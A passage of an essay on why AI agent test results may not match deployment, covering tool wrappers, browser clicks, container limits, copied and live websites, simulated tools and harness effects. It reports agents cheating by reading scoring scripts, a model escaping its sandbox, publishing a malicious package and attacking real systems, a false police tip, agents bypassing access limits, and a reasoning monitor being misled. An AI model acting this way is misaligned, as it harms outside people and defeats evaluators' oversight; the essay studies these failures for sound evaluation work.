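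The study provides little evidence on whether a wrapped tool is the same action as the command it wraps, because most of its typed tools did not wrap commands. Mak and colleagues compared a shell with 60 typed tools they wrote for TheAgentCompany, 54 of which were functions of the office services, such as sending a chat message or creating a GitLab issue. A direct test would compare a shell with typed versions of `grep`, `cat` and `git` that run the real commands.

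### A typed tool that can do what the command does

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the direct test. It set agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow (mainly IT support), GitLab and ERPNext (company records such as orders and invoices). One agent had a browser, another had a terminal, and a third had ready-made typed tools from a *tool server*, a program that offers an application's functions to a model.

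With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool-server agent, which used the ready-made tools, completed only 32.9% of the tasks, while the terminal agent completed 72.7%. Part of the reason is that nearly two thirds of the ServiceNow tasks needed something that no tool offered, such as ordering an item from the catalogue. On the 444 tasks that were possible with all three interfaces, the tool-server agent completed 51.6% and the terminal agent again completed 72.7%. Even where a tool existed, it often accepted only a few of the fields that the platform accepted.

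On ServiceNow, 97.3% of the terminal agent's calls ran `curl`, a program that sends requests to web services. Bechard and colleagues then built a single typed tool for the same job and gave it to an agent with no shell or files. The model specifies the type of request, the address and the contents, and the tool sends one real request and returns the response.

| Share of all 729 tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
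|---|---|---|
| Ready-made typed tools | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Browser | 72.2% | 79.9% |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| One general request tool | 73.5% | 79.2% |

The standard error on each score is about 1.5 points, so the last two rows are indistinguishable. The request tool is a one-to-one tool in the full sense, and it leaves the model nearly all the freedom it had with `curl`. This is good evidence that putting a command behind a typed tool needn't change how much an agent gets done, if the tool keeps the command's options. The request tool was also much cheaper, at $0.15 a task with Sonnet against $0.56 for the terminal.

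Like Bechard and colleagues, I expect results from the shell and the request tool to differ on bigger jobs. Most of their tasks needed only a few requests. An agent that has to correct a field in dozens of records can write one loop in a shell, but with the request tool it has to make a call for each record. A shell can also save a huge response to a file and search it there, while the request tool puts the whole response into the model's context.

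An older experiment shows how easily a shell can go unnoticed in a result. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPWorld*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 desktop tasks using screen control, the applications' own typed tools, or both. Their main "GUI-Only" setup, named after the graphical user interface, also included bash. When they took bash away, success fell in every setup:

| Setup | With bash | Without bash |
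|---|---|---|
| Screen control | 70.65% | 67.00% |
| Typed application tools | 53.23% | 43.00% |
| Both | 75.12% | 65.50% |

The runs without bash also lacked a file-editing tool, so the difference can't be attributed to bash alone. Success fell most on hard tasks in the combined setup, from 51.11% to 28.89%, and rose very slightly on easy tasks with screen control. Someone who read the main "GUI-Only" score as a measure of mouse and keyboard skill would overestimate the agent, particularly if the deployed version had no shell.

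### Wrapped commands on a phone

The experiment that most resembles wrapping `grep` took place on Android phones, which can receive shell commands from a computer through a program called `adb`. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on the 116 tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark, first with bash alone and then with bash plus four tools that wrap `adb` shell commands. The tools query a database, read a file, write a file and find files.

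For six of the eight combinations of model and harness, success changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The two exceptions both used GPT-5.3 Codex, which gained 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in the other. These are the results in Terminus-2, a later version of Terminal-Bench's test agent:

| Model | Bash only | Bash and four wrapped tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% |
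| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% |

The four tools moved Codex from last place to first. Scores varied enough between runs that its small lead over Sonnet could be chance, but its rise from last place is too large to be. So a ranking can fail to carry over because of tools that only do what the agent could already do in bash.

Gu and colleagues point to quotation marks as one cause, since Codex often got the quoting wrong in bash and the tools handled it. Among Codex's failed runs, the share in which it quit too early also fell from 26% to 12%, while the share in which it checked its work poorly rose by 9 percentage points. A run that used to end early can now last long enough to go wrong later, so the rise doesn't mean the tools made Codex careless.

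They also compared these agents with agents that tap and swipe on the screen, and the best command-line agent did slightly better. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the interface, because the screen agents used different and mostly much smaller models.

### What a shell gives an agent the chance to do

These scores concern capability. For conduct, the important thing about a wrapper may be which kinds of misbehaviour it makes possible.

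While Mak and colleagues were developing their tests, they caught agents with shell access cheating. Some agents found the benchmark's public code repository and took the answers from its scoring scripts. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues then blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they reported.

The 60 typed tools included no way to open an arbitrary web address, so an agent with only those tools couldn't have fetched the scoring scripts. The absence of that kind of cheating would be no evidence of what the agent would do with a shell. A company that tests an agent with typed tools and later gives it bash hasn't tested it for the things that only bash allows. I think this gap is more serious than any of the differences in score.

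Restricting an agent to typed tools doesn't reliably block such routes either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' tool-server agent needed data that none of its tools could reach. It used its tools to create a script on the platform's server, then ran the script to get the data. An auditor would probably find that harder to follow than a plain request for the same records.

### Reading a page and clicking on it

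Browser tools differ both in how they show the model a page and in how they deliver its clicks.

A web page's structure, sent as text, can include a button that a user would have to scroll to see. It usually leaves out colours, the contents of pictures and whether one element covers another. A screenshot shows those things, but only for the part of the page visible in the window.

This could matter for safety tests. If an attacker hides an instruction in white text on a white background, an agent that reads the page structure may receive it, while an agent that works from screenshots sees a blank space. If the instruction is inside a picture, the screenshot agent may receive it and the other agent will miss it. An attack success rate from one kind of agent is therefore weak evidence about the other, even with the same model and the same page.

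A click can also reach the page in two ways. A harness can imitate a mouse. The browser then finds the top element at that position and produces the usual series of events as the pointer arrives, presses and releases. Or a script can send a click event straight to the chosen element. The scripted event skips the pointer's movement and can reach a button that something else is covering. The browser also marks it as coming from a script, and some pages ignore such events.

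If a cookie notice covers a "Submit" button, a mouse click lands on the notice and submits nothing, while a scripted click still goes through. A test harness that used scripted clicks would therefore record a success on a page where a deployed agent with a mouse would first have to see the notice and close it.

Test designers wrap actions differently, sometimes within one benchmark. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated laboratory instruments that run in a browser. Its software sends events directly to page elements when it can and uses mouse events for the other controls. It also lets agents choose from a drop-down list in one action, though a person using a mouse would need at least two clicks. Yan and colleagues used a program that imitates mouse and keyboard input for the whole desktop. Bechard and colleagues' browser agent could use both page structure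 and screenshots.

None of these studies varied the method while holding the model, pages and tasks fixed, and controlled comparisons of scripted and mouse clicks are hard to find. For now, the case for substituting one kind of browser tool for another rests mostly on knowledge of how browsers work. That knowledge gives reasons to expect problems on some pages, but no estimate of how often they occur.

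Better evidence shows that a click differs from the request it seems to send. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the browser agent could do this in two clicks. The terminal agent found what looked like the right address, sent the request and received a success code, but nothing happened. The feature depends on cookies that the browser keeps, and none of the terminal agents worked out how to reproduce them, so they failed every task of this kind.

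Overall scores can hide such differences. With Sonnet on ServiceNow, the terminal agent completed 73.6% of the tasks and the browser agent 72.4%, but the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed and failed 51 that the browser agent solved. Some of this is chance variation in single runs, but a buyer who assumed from the scores that the two agents were interchangeable could be wrong about many individual tasks.

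### Tools that a model already knows

Developers train models to use particular tools, and the models keep the habits from that training. A model may get worse results with a tool that does the same thing as a familiar one but has a different name or format.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built one harness for models from seven families and adjusted its tools where the families differed. GPT models tend to change code with a command called `apply_patch`, which takes the edit as a block of text in a special layout. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better when the same functions were split into separate tools. Line numbers in the file view helped most models, but Grok had trouble separating them from the text, so Gupta and colleagues turned them off for Grok.

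An evaluator could reasonably describe any of these versions as a direct wrapper around a real file operation. They all perform the same operation on the file, but the model is more likely to call some of them correctly than others.

Some format differences change the operation too. Suppose a model calls an editing tool to replace `timeout = 30` with `timeout = 60`, and the line occurs three times in the file. One tool may silently change all three. Gupta and colleagues' tool rejects the call and returns a message requesting a more precise edit. After a successful edit, it returns a list of the changed lines. A model that relies on this protection could damage files by making the same call to the first tool.

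Their harness matched or exceeded the published score for 61 of 66 pairs of model and benchmark. That result reflects the whole harness, so we can't tell from it how much the tool formats contributed. The phone experiment gives a better idea of how large their effect could be, since adding a few tools raised one model's score by up to 14 points and barely changed the others' scores.

This makes it hard to design a neutral test. Giving every model identical tools favours models that learned on similar ones. Fitting the tools to each model removes that advantage, but the score then applies to a combination of model and tools that customers may never use. To predict behaviour in deployment, it makes sense to test with the tools the deployed product will have, including the same names, argument formats and error messages. An evaluator who doesn't know what those will be could run part of the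 test under two or three wrappers and publish how much the results vary.

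## What answers a tool call in a test and in deployment

An evaluator can give a test agent exactly the same tools as the deployed product and still get a misleading result, because a tool only delivers a request. A container, website or mail server answers it, and the one in the test is rarely the one that users have. The environment premise holds if the two answer alike. In practice, the test version can be anything from a container with slightly too little memory to a "search engine" made of a few lines of code.

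### Memory, processors and time

Every Terminal-Bench task comes with its own container, but that doesn't guarantee that all models take the same test. Containers also have limits on memory and processor use, and in February 2026 Anthropic showed that these limits alone can shift a score.

The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time, and varied only the resources. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, lists six settings: the resources each task specifies, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times that amount, and no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

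Part of the cause is how the memory limits were set. The software that runs containers takes two figures for memory, the amount it guarantees and the ceiling at which it shuts the container down. According to ZenML, which summarises the experiments in a database of engineering case studies, Anthropic's system had used the task's figure for both, which left no room for a brief spike. If a task specifies 2 gigabytes and the agent installs a data-analysis library that briefly needs 2.3, the software shuts the container down during the installation, and the agent fails a task that it might have solved. At the strictest setting, the rate of such infrastructure errors was 5.8%.

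Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra memory and processing power mainly prevent these accidents. Beyond that, they also help the agent solve tasks. With plenty of memory, an agent can load a whole dataset at once or install the heaviest library for the job, while a tight limit favours an agent that writes leaner code. Evaluators should eliminate the accidents, which are noise. The help with solving tasks is a real difference between environments, and it will recur in deployment. An agent on a small rented server will perform roughly as it did under the tight limit, and one on a powerful workstation roughly as it did under the generous limit, so neither result is the model's true score.

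The experiments used a single model, so they don't show whether the limits can change a ranking. That could happen if some models need higher limits than others, and models differ widely in how much they use. Terminal-Bench reports that, on the current version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 also ran into time limits that hardly affected the leading models, so a shorter limit would probably have lowered its score more than theirs.

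Chance produces differences of a similar size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the attempt used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off. If each of two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has one of about 2.1, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference even when the containers match. samsen-knowledge's *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's experiments, recommends scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the evaluators have published their configuration, advice that is lenient given the calculation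 above.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's approach. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits loose enough not to affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and the remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the models' length limits. Under the new numbering scheme, any change to the agent's resources requires a new major version, and every model has to be tested again.

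Generous limits are right for comparing models, but they make scores less useful for predicting deployment because they remove a difficulty that some users' agents will face. A company whose coding agent works in small containers with a ten-minute limit should expect it to do worse than its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, and would learn more by running a sample of the tasks under its own limits.

### Copied websites and live ones

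A copied website can differ from the original much more than one container differs from another. The simplest copy is a cached snapshot, which stores parts of a site as they were on one day. As Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), an agent can't explore such a copy beyond the route that somebody recorded. A self-hosted copy, like the sites in WebArena, is working software on the evaluator's server. The agent can explore it freely, but a full replica of a modern site is so hard to build that these tests cover only a few sites.

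Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest morning train. On a typical self-hosted copy of a booking site, the agent is already logged in, the fares are the ones the evaluator loaded, and nothing interrupts it. On the live site, a bot check may end the attempt at the start. If it doesn't, a cookie notice may cover the search box, the login may require a code from the user's phone, and the cheapest fare may sell out between the search and the payment. An evaluator could build each of these obstacles into the copy, but only if they anticipated it.

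Xue and colleagues saw some of these problems when they ran six agents on live sites. Three of the agents, including the two best, took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-ups. Because site content changes, 47% of the 650 tasks they sampled from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, had become impossible or had an outdated reference solution.

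Success rates on Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark, were much lower than the figures close to 90% that developers had recently reported on WebVoyager, then the most widely used live-web test. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders gave 61% to OpenAI's Operator and 56% to Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. One of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and the other three did no better than it did.

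It is tempting to read this as the price of moving from copied websites to live ones. That would be a mistake, because WebVoyager also uses live websites:

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | Live sites | Live sites |
| Websites | 15 | 136 |
| Source of the tasks | Mostly a language model, starting from Mind2Web tasks | Mostly tasks that people wrote for Mind2Web |
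| Success of a very simple search agent | 51% | 22% |
| Top scores in early 2025 | About 90% | 61% |

The simple agent in the fourth row only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, yet it solved half of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks. Xue and colleagues told the six main agents not to use Google, which closed that shortcut. WebVoyager's automatic grader also passed many final answers that falsely claimed success. So the drop is mostly evidence that WebVoyager's tasks were easy and its grading lenient. The test overstated what agents could do even though it used the real web.

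A proper comparison would give one agent the same tasks on a website and on its copy. The closest results from Xue and colleagues are human-graded ones for Claude 3.7, which succeeded in 55.1% of a sample of runs on WebArena's copied sites and 56.3% on live sites. The tasks were different, so the close match is probably a coincidence, and it doesn't show that copies are good enough.

The WebArena figure is more useful as evidence about grading. WebArena's rule-based checks passed only 30.8% of the runs, while human graders passed 55.1%. A 24-point grading error could hide any effect of the copied environment, or make one appear where none exists. Grading is also hard on live sites, because the evaluator can't check an airline's database to see whether a booking exists. Xue and colleagues built a judge model that uses selected screenshots and the list of actions. It agreed with people about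 86% of the time, and its overall success rates were off by an average of 3.8 points.

Those agents are now several generations old, and their scores don't show how well current agents perform, but the problems with measurement remain. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) still finds "pervasive shortcomings" in how researchers evaluate web agents, and says software struggles to verify that an agent has finished its task partly because live sites constantly change. If one company tests its agent in March and another in June, the two agents may have faced different versions of the same sites.

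Even a live test can use an unusually easy sample of the web. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection because no agent could finish the tasks there. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but a user who asks an agent to buy concert tickets will send it to that kind of site.

### Prepared answers and invented ones

Some tests should not send tool calls to real websites. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests, using 440 tasks in 11 categories that range from copyright violations to terrorism. One task tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. All 104 tools are synthetic. The dark-web search tool returns two made-up addresses if the query contains the word "passport", and otherwise reports that it found nothing.

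Safety is the obvious reason for this design, but Andriushchenko and colleagues also wanted cheap, quick tests and more reliable grading. A run of the public tasks with GPT-4o cost $1 to $4, and the main evaluations took about ten minutes. With fixed tools, if the invented world has only one forger, with one email address, a few lines of code can check whether the agent wrote to that address.

They acknowledge that synthetic tools make the tasks "easier and less realistic", so the scores are proxies for harm and don't directly show that an agent could do harm in the world. The passport search, for example, leaves out the swindlers, dead links and police of a real criminal marketplace, where finding a genuine seller would be most of the work. The tool can also make a task artificially hard, because an agent that searches for "forged travel documents" gets no results.

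How much it matters whether a tool is real or synthetic depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that refuses before its first tool call has read only the request and the tool definitions, which could be identical in deployment. A synthetic tool is therefore nearly as good as a real one for measuring immediate refusals, as long as the model doesn't treat the situation as a test. The share of malicious tasks that an agent completes, however, depends on what each tool call returns. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentHarm's results for GPT-4o, which completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with a standard jailbreak prompt. Those figures were good evidence that GPT-4o was willing to help, but much weaker evidence that it could have obtained a passport.

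ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead had a language model write the tools' answers. The users in its tests have innocent aims, and the danger is that the agent will do damage by accident, for instance by sending money to the wrong account. Li and colleagues report that the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were realistic.

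Out of every 100 failures that ToolEmu flags, about 69 could really happen and 31 are products of the simulation or the grading. That is encouraging for such an inexpensive method, but the check covers only flagged failures, so it gives no estimate of how many real failures the simulation misses. For example, if the simulator never produces a server outage, the test can't show what an agent does during one. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the 23.9% failure rate by 68.8% and treat the result, 16%, as the real failure rate, even if the 68.8% applied equally to every agent.

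Li and colleagues catalogue 40 benchmarks of agent safety from 2023 to 2026 and conclude that the fidelity of the environment "systematically shapes reported safety". They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no more than they would by chance. The four benchmarks also covered different risks, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity. A model may resist planted instructions well but be careless with its user's goals. Still, a buyer can't treat a model's rank on one safety benchmark as its rank for safety in general.

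Simulated tools have improved along with the models that write their answers, and a simulator that draws on records of deployed agents can copy what real systems returned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained in 80 environments that allowed cheating, then placed in cybersecurity scenarios where another language model simulated every tool call. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's public models and the same model before that training misbehaved less in the same simulations.

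That experiment is more trustworthy as a comparison between models, which all faced the same kind of simulation, than as a measure of how often any of them would attack a real company.

### When the answer comes from a real system

During 2026 several evaluations had the opposite defect, in that the agents' actions reached people and organisations outside the test.

OpenAI disclosed one such failure in July. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic has since built test scenarios based partly on what it calls the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts much of the world's openly available AI software). It also concluded that evaluators needed to harden the sandbox itself, because configuring it correctly hadn't been enough.

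OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which it must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access.

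The models' actions had real consequences. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised the accounts were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

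These cases reverse the usual worry about the environment premise, because the evaluators believed that a simulation was answering the tool calls when the real internet was. The models' instructions described a simulation, but their tool results came from real systems. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it partly withdrew that explanation and judged that Mythos 5 in particular had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real.

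Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

The rate of nine in 43, or 21%, comes from a model that was instructed to hack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products, so it is a poor estimate for an agent that books trains. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for the same reasons. The company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious as the four. That search doesn't provide a good estimate either, because most of those runs presumably had no internet access and so could not have caused such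 an incident.

Tests of ordinary browsing caused trouble as well, on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
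- getting round limits in the model's own page-fetching tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The evaluation had nothing to do with hacking or deception. An evaluation that lets an agent use real webpages picked at random will eventually include one where a made-up entry does harm.

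In response, Anthropic announced at the end of August that cybersecurity evaluations should run offline by default, with internet access only in individual cases, and asked outside testers of its unreleased models to commit to the same rule. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that by October the company had ended live web access in its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

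### Fidelity without the harm

These decisions were reasonable, and they make the environment premise harder to satisfy. An agent that can't change anything outside its sandbox can't hurt anyone there, but the evaluator then has to supply a substitute for everything a deployed agent would reach.

While studying its own incidents, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. The simulation supports the claim that the newer models behave better than Mythos 5 in this setting, but it can't show whether their real rate would be close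 to 30% or close to zero.

One compromise is *read-only access*, in which the harness lets the agent load live pages but blocks it from submitting forms, sending messages or making purchases. This would have stopped the false police tip. The agent still encounters much of what copied sites lack, including pop-ups, changing prices and the variety of the web.

Blocking form submissions wouldn't have stopped everything in Anthropic's October report. Two of the four kinds of action, those involving restricted data and the page-fetching tool, were ways of reading what the agent wasn't supposed to read. Reading can also affect live sites. Opening a link can confirm a subscription or cancel an appointment, and thousands of test runs can overload a small website without submitting anything. A harness that blocks forms therefore also needs a list of permitted sites, which partly restricts the agent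 in the way a copied web does.

Read-only access also cuts tasks short. An agent booking a train has to stop at the payment button, so the evaluator can't find out whether it would have noticed a wrong date on the confirmation page.

A *mock service* is imitation software that accepts the agent's messages, orders or changes during a test and records them without sending anything outside the evaluator's machines. Because the agent can finish the job, the evaluator can check the result as well as the steps that led to it.

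Mock services tend to be more reliable than real ones, which time out, reject valid requests and return incomplete lists. Failed tool calls were among the disturbances that hurt agents' performance most in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, so a mock mail server that never fails will overstate how well an agent would do with a real one. Evaluators can fix this fairly easily if they know how often the real service fails and make the mock fail equally often. It is harder to imitate years of accumulated clutter, such as a mailbox with 40,000 messages and three contacts with the same first name.

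The two methods combine well. The agent could read live pages from a permitted list, and the harness could send every attempt to change something to a mock service. But if the agent books a seat through the mock and then reloads the live page, the seat will still be on sale. Such a contradiction can confuse an honest agent or reveal that it is being tested.

Some questions can only be answered with live access and no block on changes, so Anthropic supervises those tests. Its monitoring software checks tool calls before they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that these live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Separate monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements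 that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

Two of Anthropic's other recommendations take almost no effort. Evaluators should confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often look outside the exercise for a solution when there is none within it. Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the model turns out to have access. A statement of fact, such as "You do not have internet access", can turn out to be wrong, as it did in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the model then has a reason to doubt what else it has read about its situation.

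How realistic a test needs to be also depends on when in the run the behaviour occurs. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will send a false tip to the police needs a realistic page and form, but can stop the run at the click, because the server's reply can't affect a decision the agent has already made. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent would then notice its mistake and try to withdraw the tip also needs convincing replies to the submission and to whatever the agent does next. Safe substitutes can therefore be used with fairly little loss in tests of whether an agent takes a first harmful step, but tests of long tasks and of how agents recover from their own errors depend much more on whether the substitute keeps responding as the real system would.

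## The harness around the tools

Even with identical tools, a deployed harness can differ from the test harness in its system prompt, permissions, stopping rules and handling of old messages. The harness premise holds if these differences have little effect on the model's behaviour. The direct way to check is to change the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed, and see how behaviour changes.

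Such an experiment also needs a *rerun* of the same model on the same tasks in the same harness, because scores vary between identical runs. Most published comparisons of harnesses have no rerun, and some of the effects they report may be just this variation.

### Similar scores, different bills

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. The models scored much the same in the three harnesses. "Tokens per solved task" is the total number of tokens a model used in a harness, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

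| Harness | Qwen, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, solved | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The harnesses' scores differed by at most 2 points with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax, and the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from zero to 18 points. Harnesses with equal scores can still fail in different ways. Vats and Golev classified 14 of OpenHands-SDK's 100 attempts as submissions of plausible but wrong solutions, and none of the other two harnesses' attempts, so OpenHands-SDK users would have to check finished work more carefully.

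With 50 tasks and no reruns, that study couldn't separate a small harness effect from noise. In October, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, dealt with both problems. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one harness. mini-SWE-agent, the bash-only harness, keeps the whole conversation until it no longer fits. The other two add file tools, long system prompts and automatic summaries of old messages. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted the rest, with these success rates (a second figure is a rerun):

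| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

The Claude row covers 391 tasks and the others about 445. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, even though mini-SWE-agent has only about 100 lines of code. For each model separately, the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points between the two. OpenCode scored about as well as the other harnesses with DeepSeek and Claude, but 8 to 9 points lower with Qwen3.8-27B. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when its response hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed.

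The first version of *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) covered five models, and OpenCode looked like the worst of the three harnesses. The revised version added two models, and OpenCode was the best harness for one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With that model, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. A harness effect measured on one model is therefore poor evidence of the effect on another.

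Changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. Changing the model changed 26%. If 33 of the 45 tasks always came out the same way and the other 12 were coin flips, two runs would disagree on about six tasks, or 13%.

A single run can also give the false impression that the harness affects scores. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

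Costs varied much more than scores, though the difference again depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. One reason is that a harness resends its fixed instructions and tool definitions at every step. These take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the harness that resends the least isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three.

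These figures cast doubt on the fortyfold difference that Vats and Golev found. Their total for Goose with Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. The per-turn figure is lower than mini-SWE-agent's fixed text alone, even though Goose is a heavyweight harness that loads a list of the project's files in advance. Vats and Golev mention that harnesses may count tokens differently, and this probably explains a good part of the gap.

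If a company caps spending per task in deployment, an agent whose harness uses three times as many tokens will reach the cap sooner and may not finish tasks that it completed in a test without a cap.

### Why other studies find larger effects

Several studies report that the harness matters almost as much as the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a set of 350 real software problems from June 2026, compared five harnesses built in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved the score by 27.4 points, while switching among nine models moved it by 29.4. *Harness-Bench* found a spread of 23.8 points across six harnesses.

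Faulty connections can produce gaps of this size. An *adapter* is the code that passes a benchmark's task to a harness and collects the result. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, with the same model, OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is twice the spread between the harnesses. It is weak evidence of how OpenClaw would perform in a product whose developers had connected it properly, but it is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which one harness does surprisingly badly.

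Another cause is how the harness manages the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the harness selects what to keep. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness that do this differently. With a window of only 20,480 tokens, the better configuration produced 72 complete solutions out of 169, compared with 43 for the other. With a wide window, the two had similar results on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, although a gap remained on a third benchmark. A company that runs a small model on its own hardware may be working with a small window, while most users of large commercial models are closer to the wide-window case.

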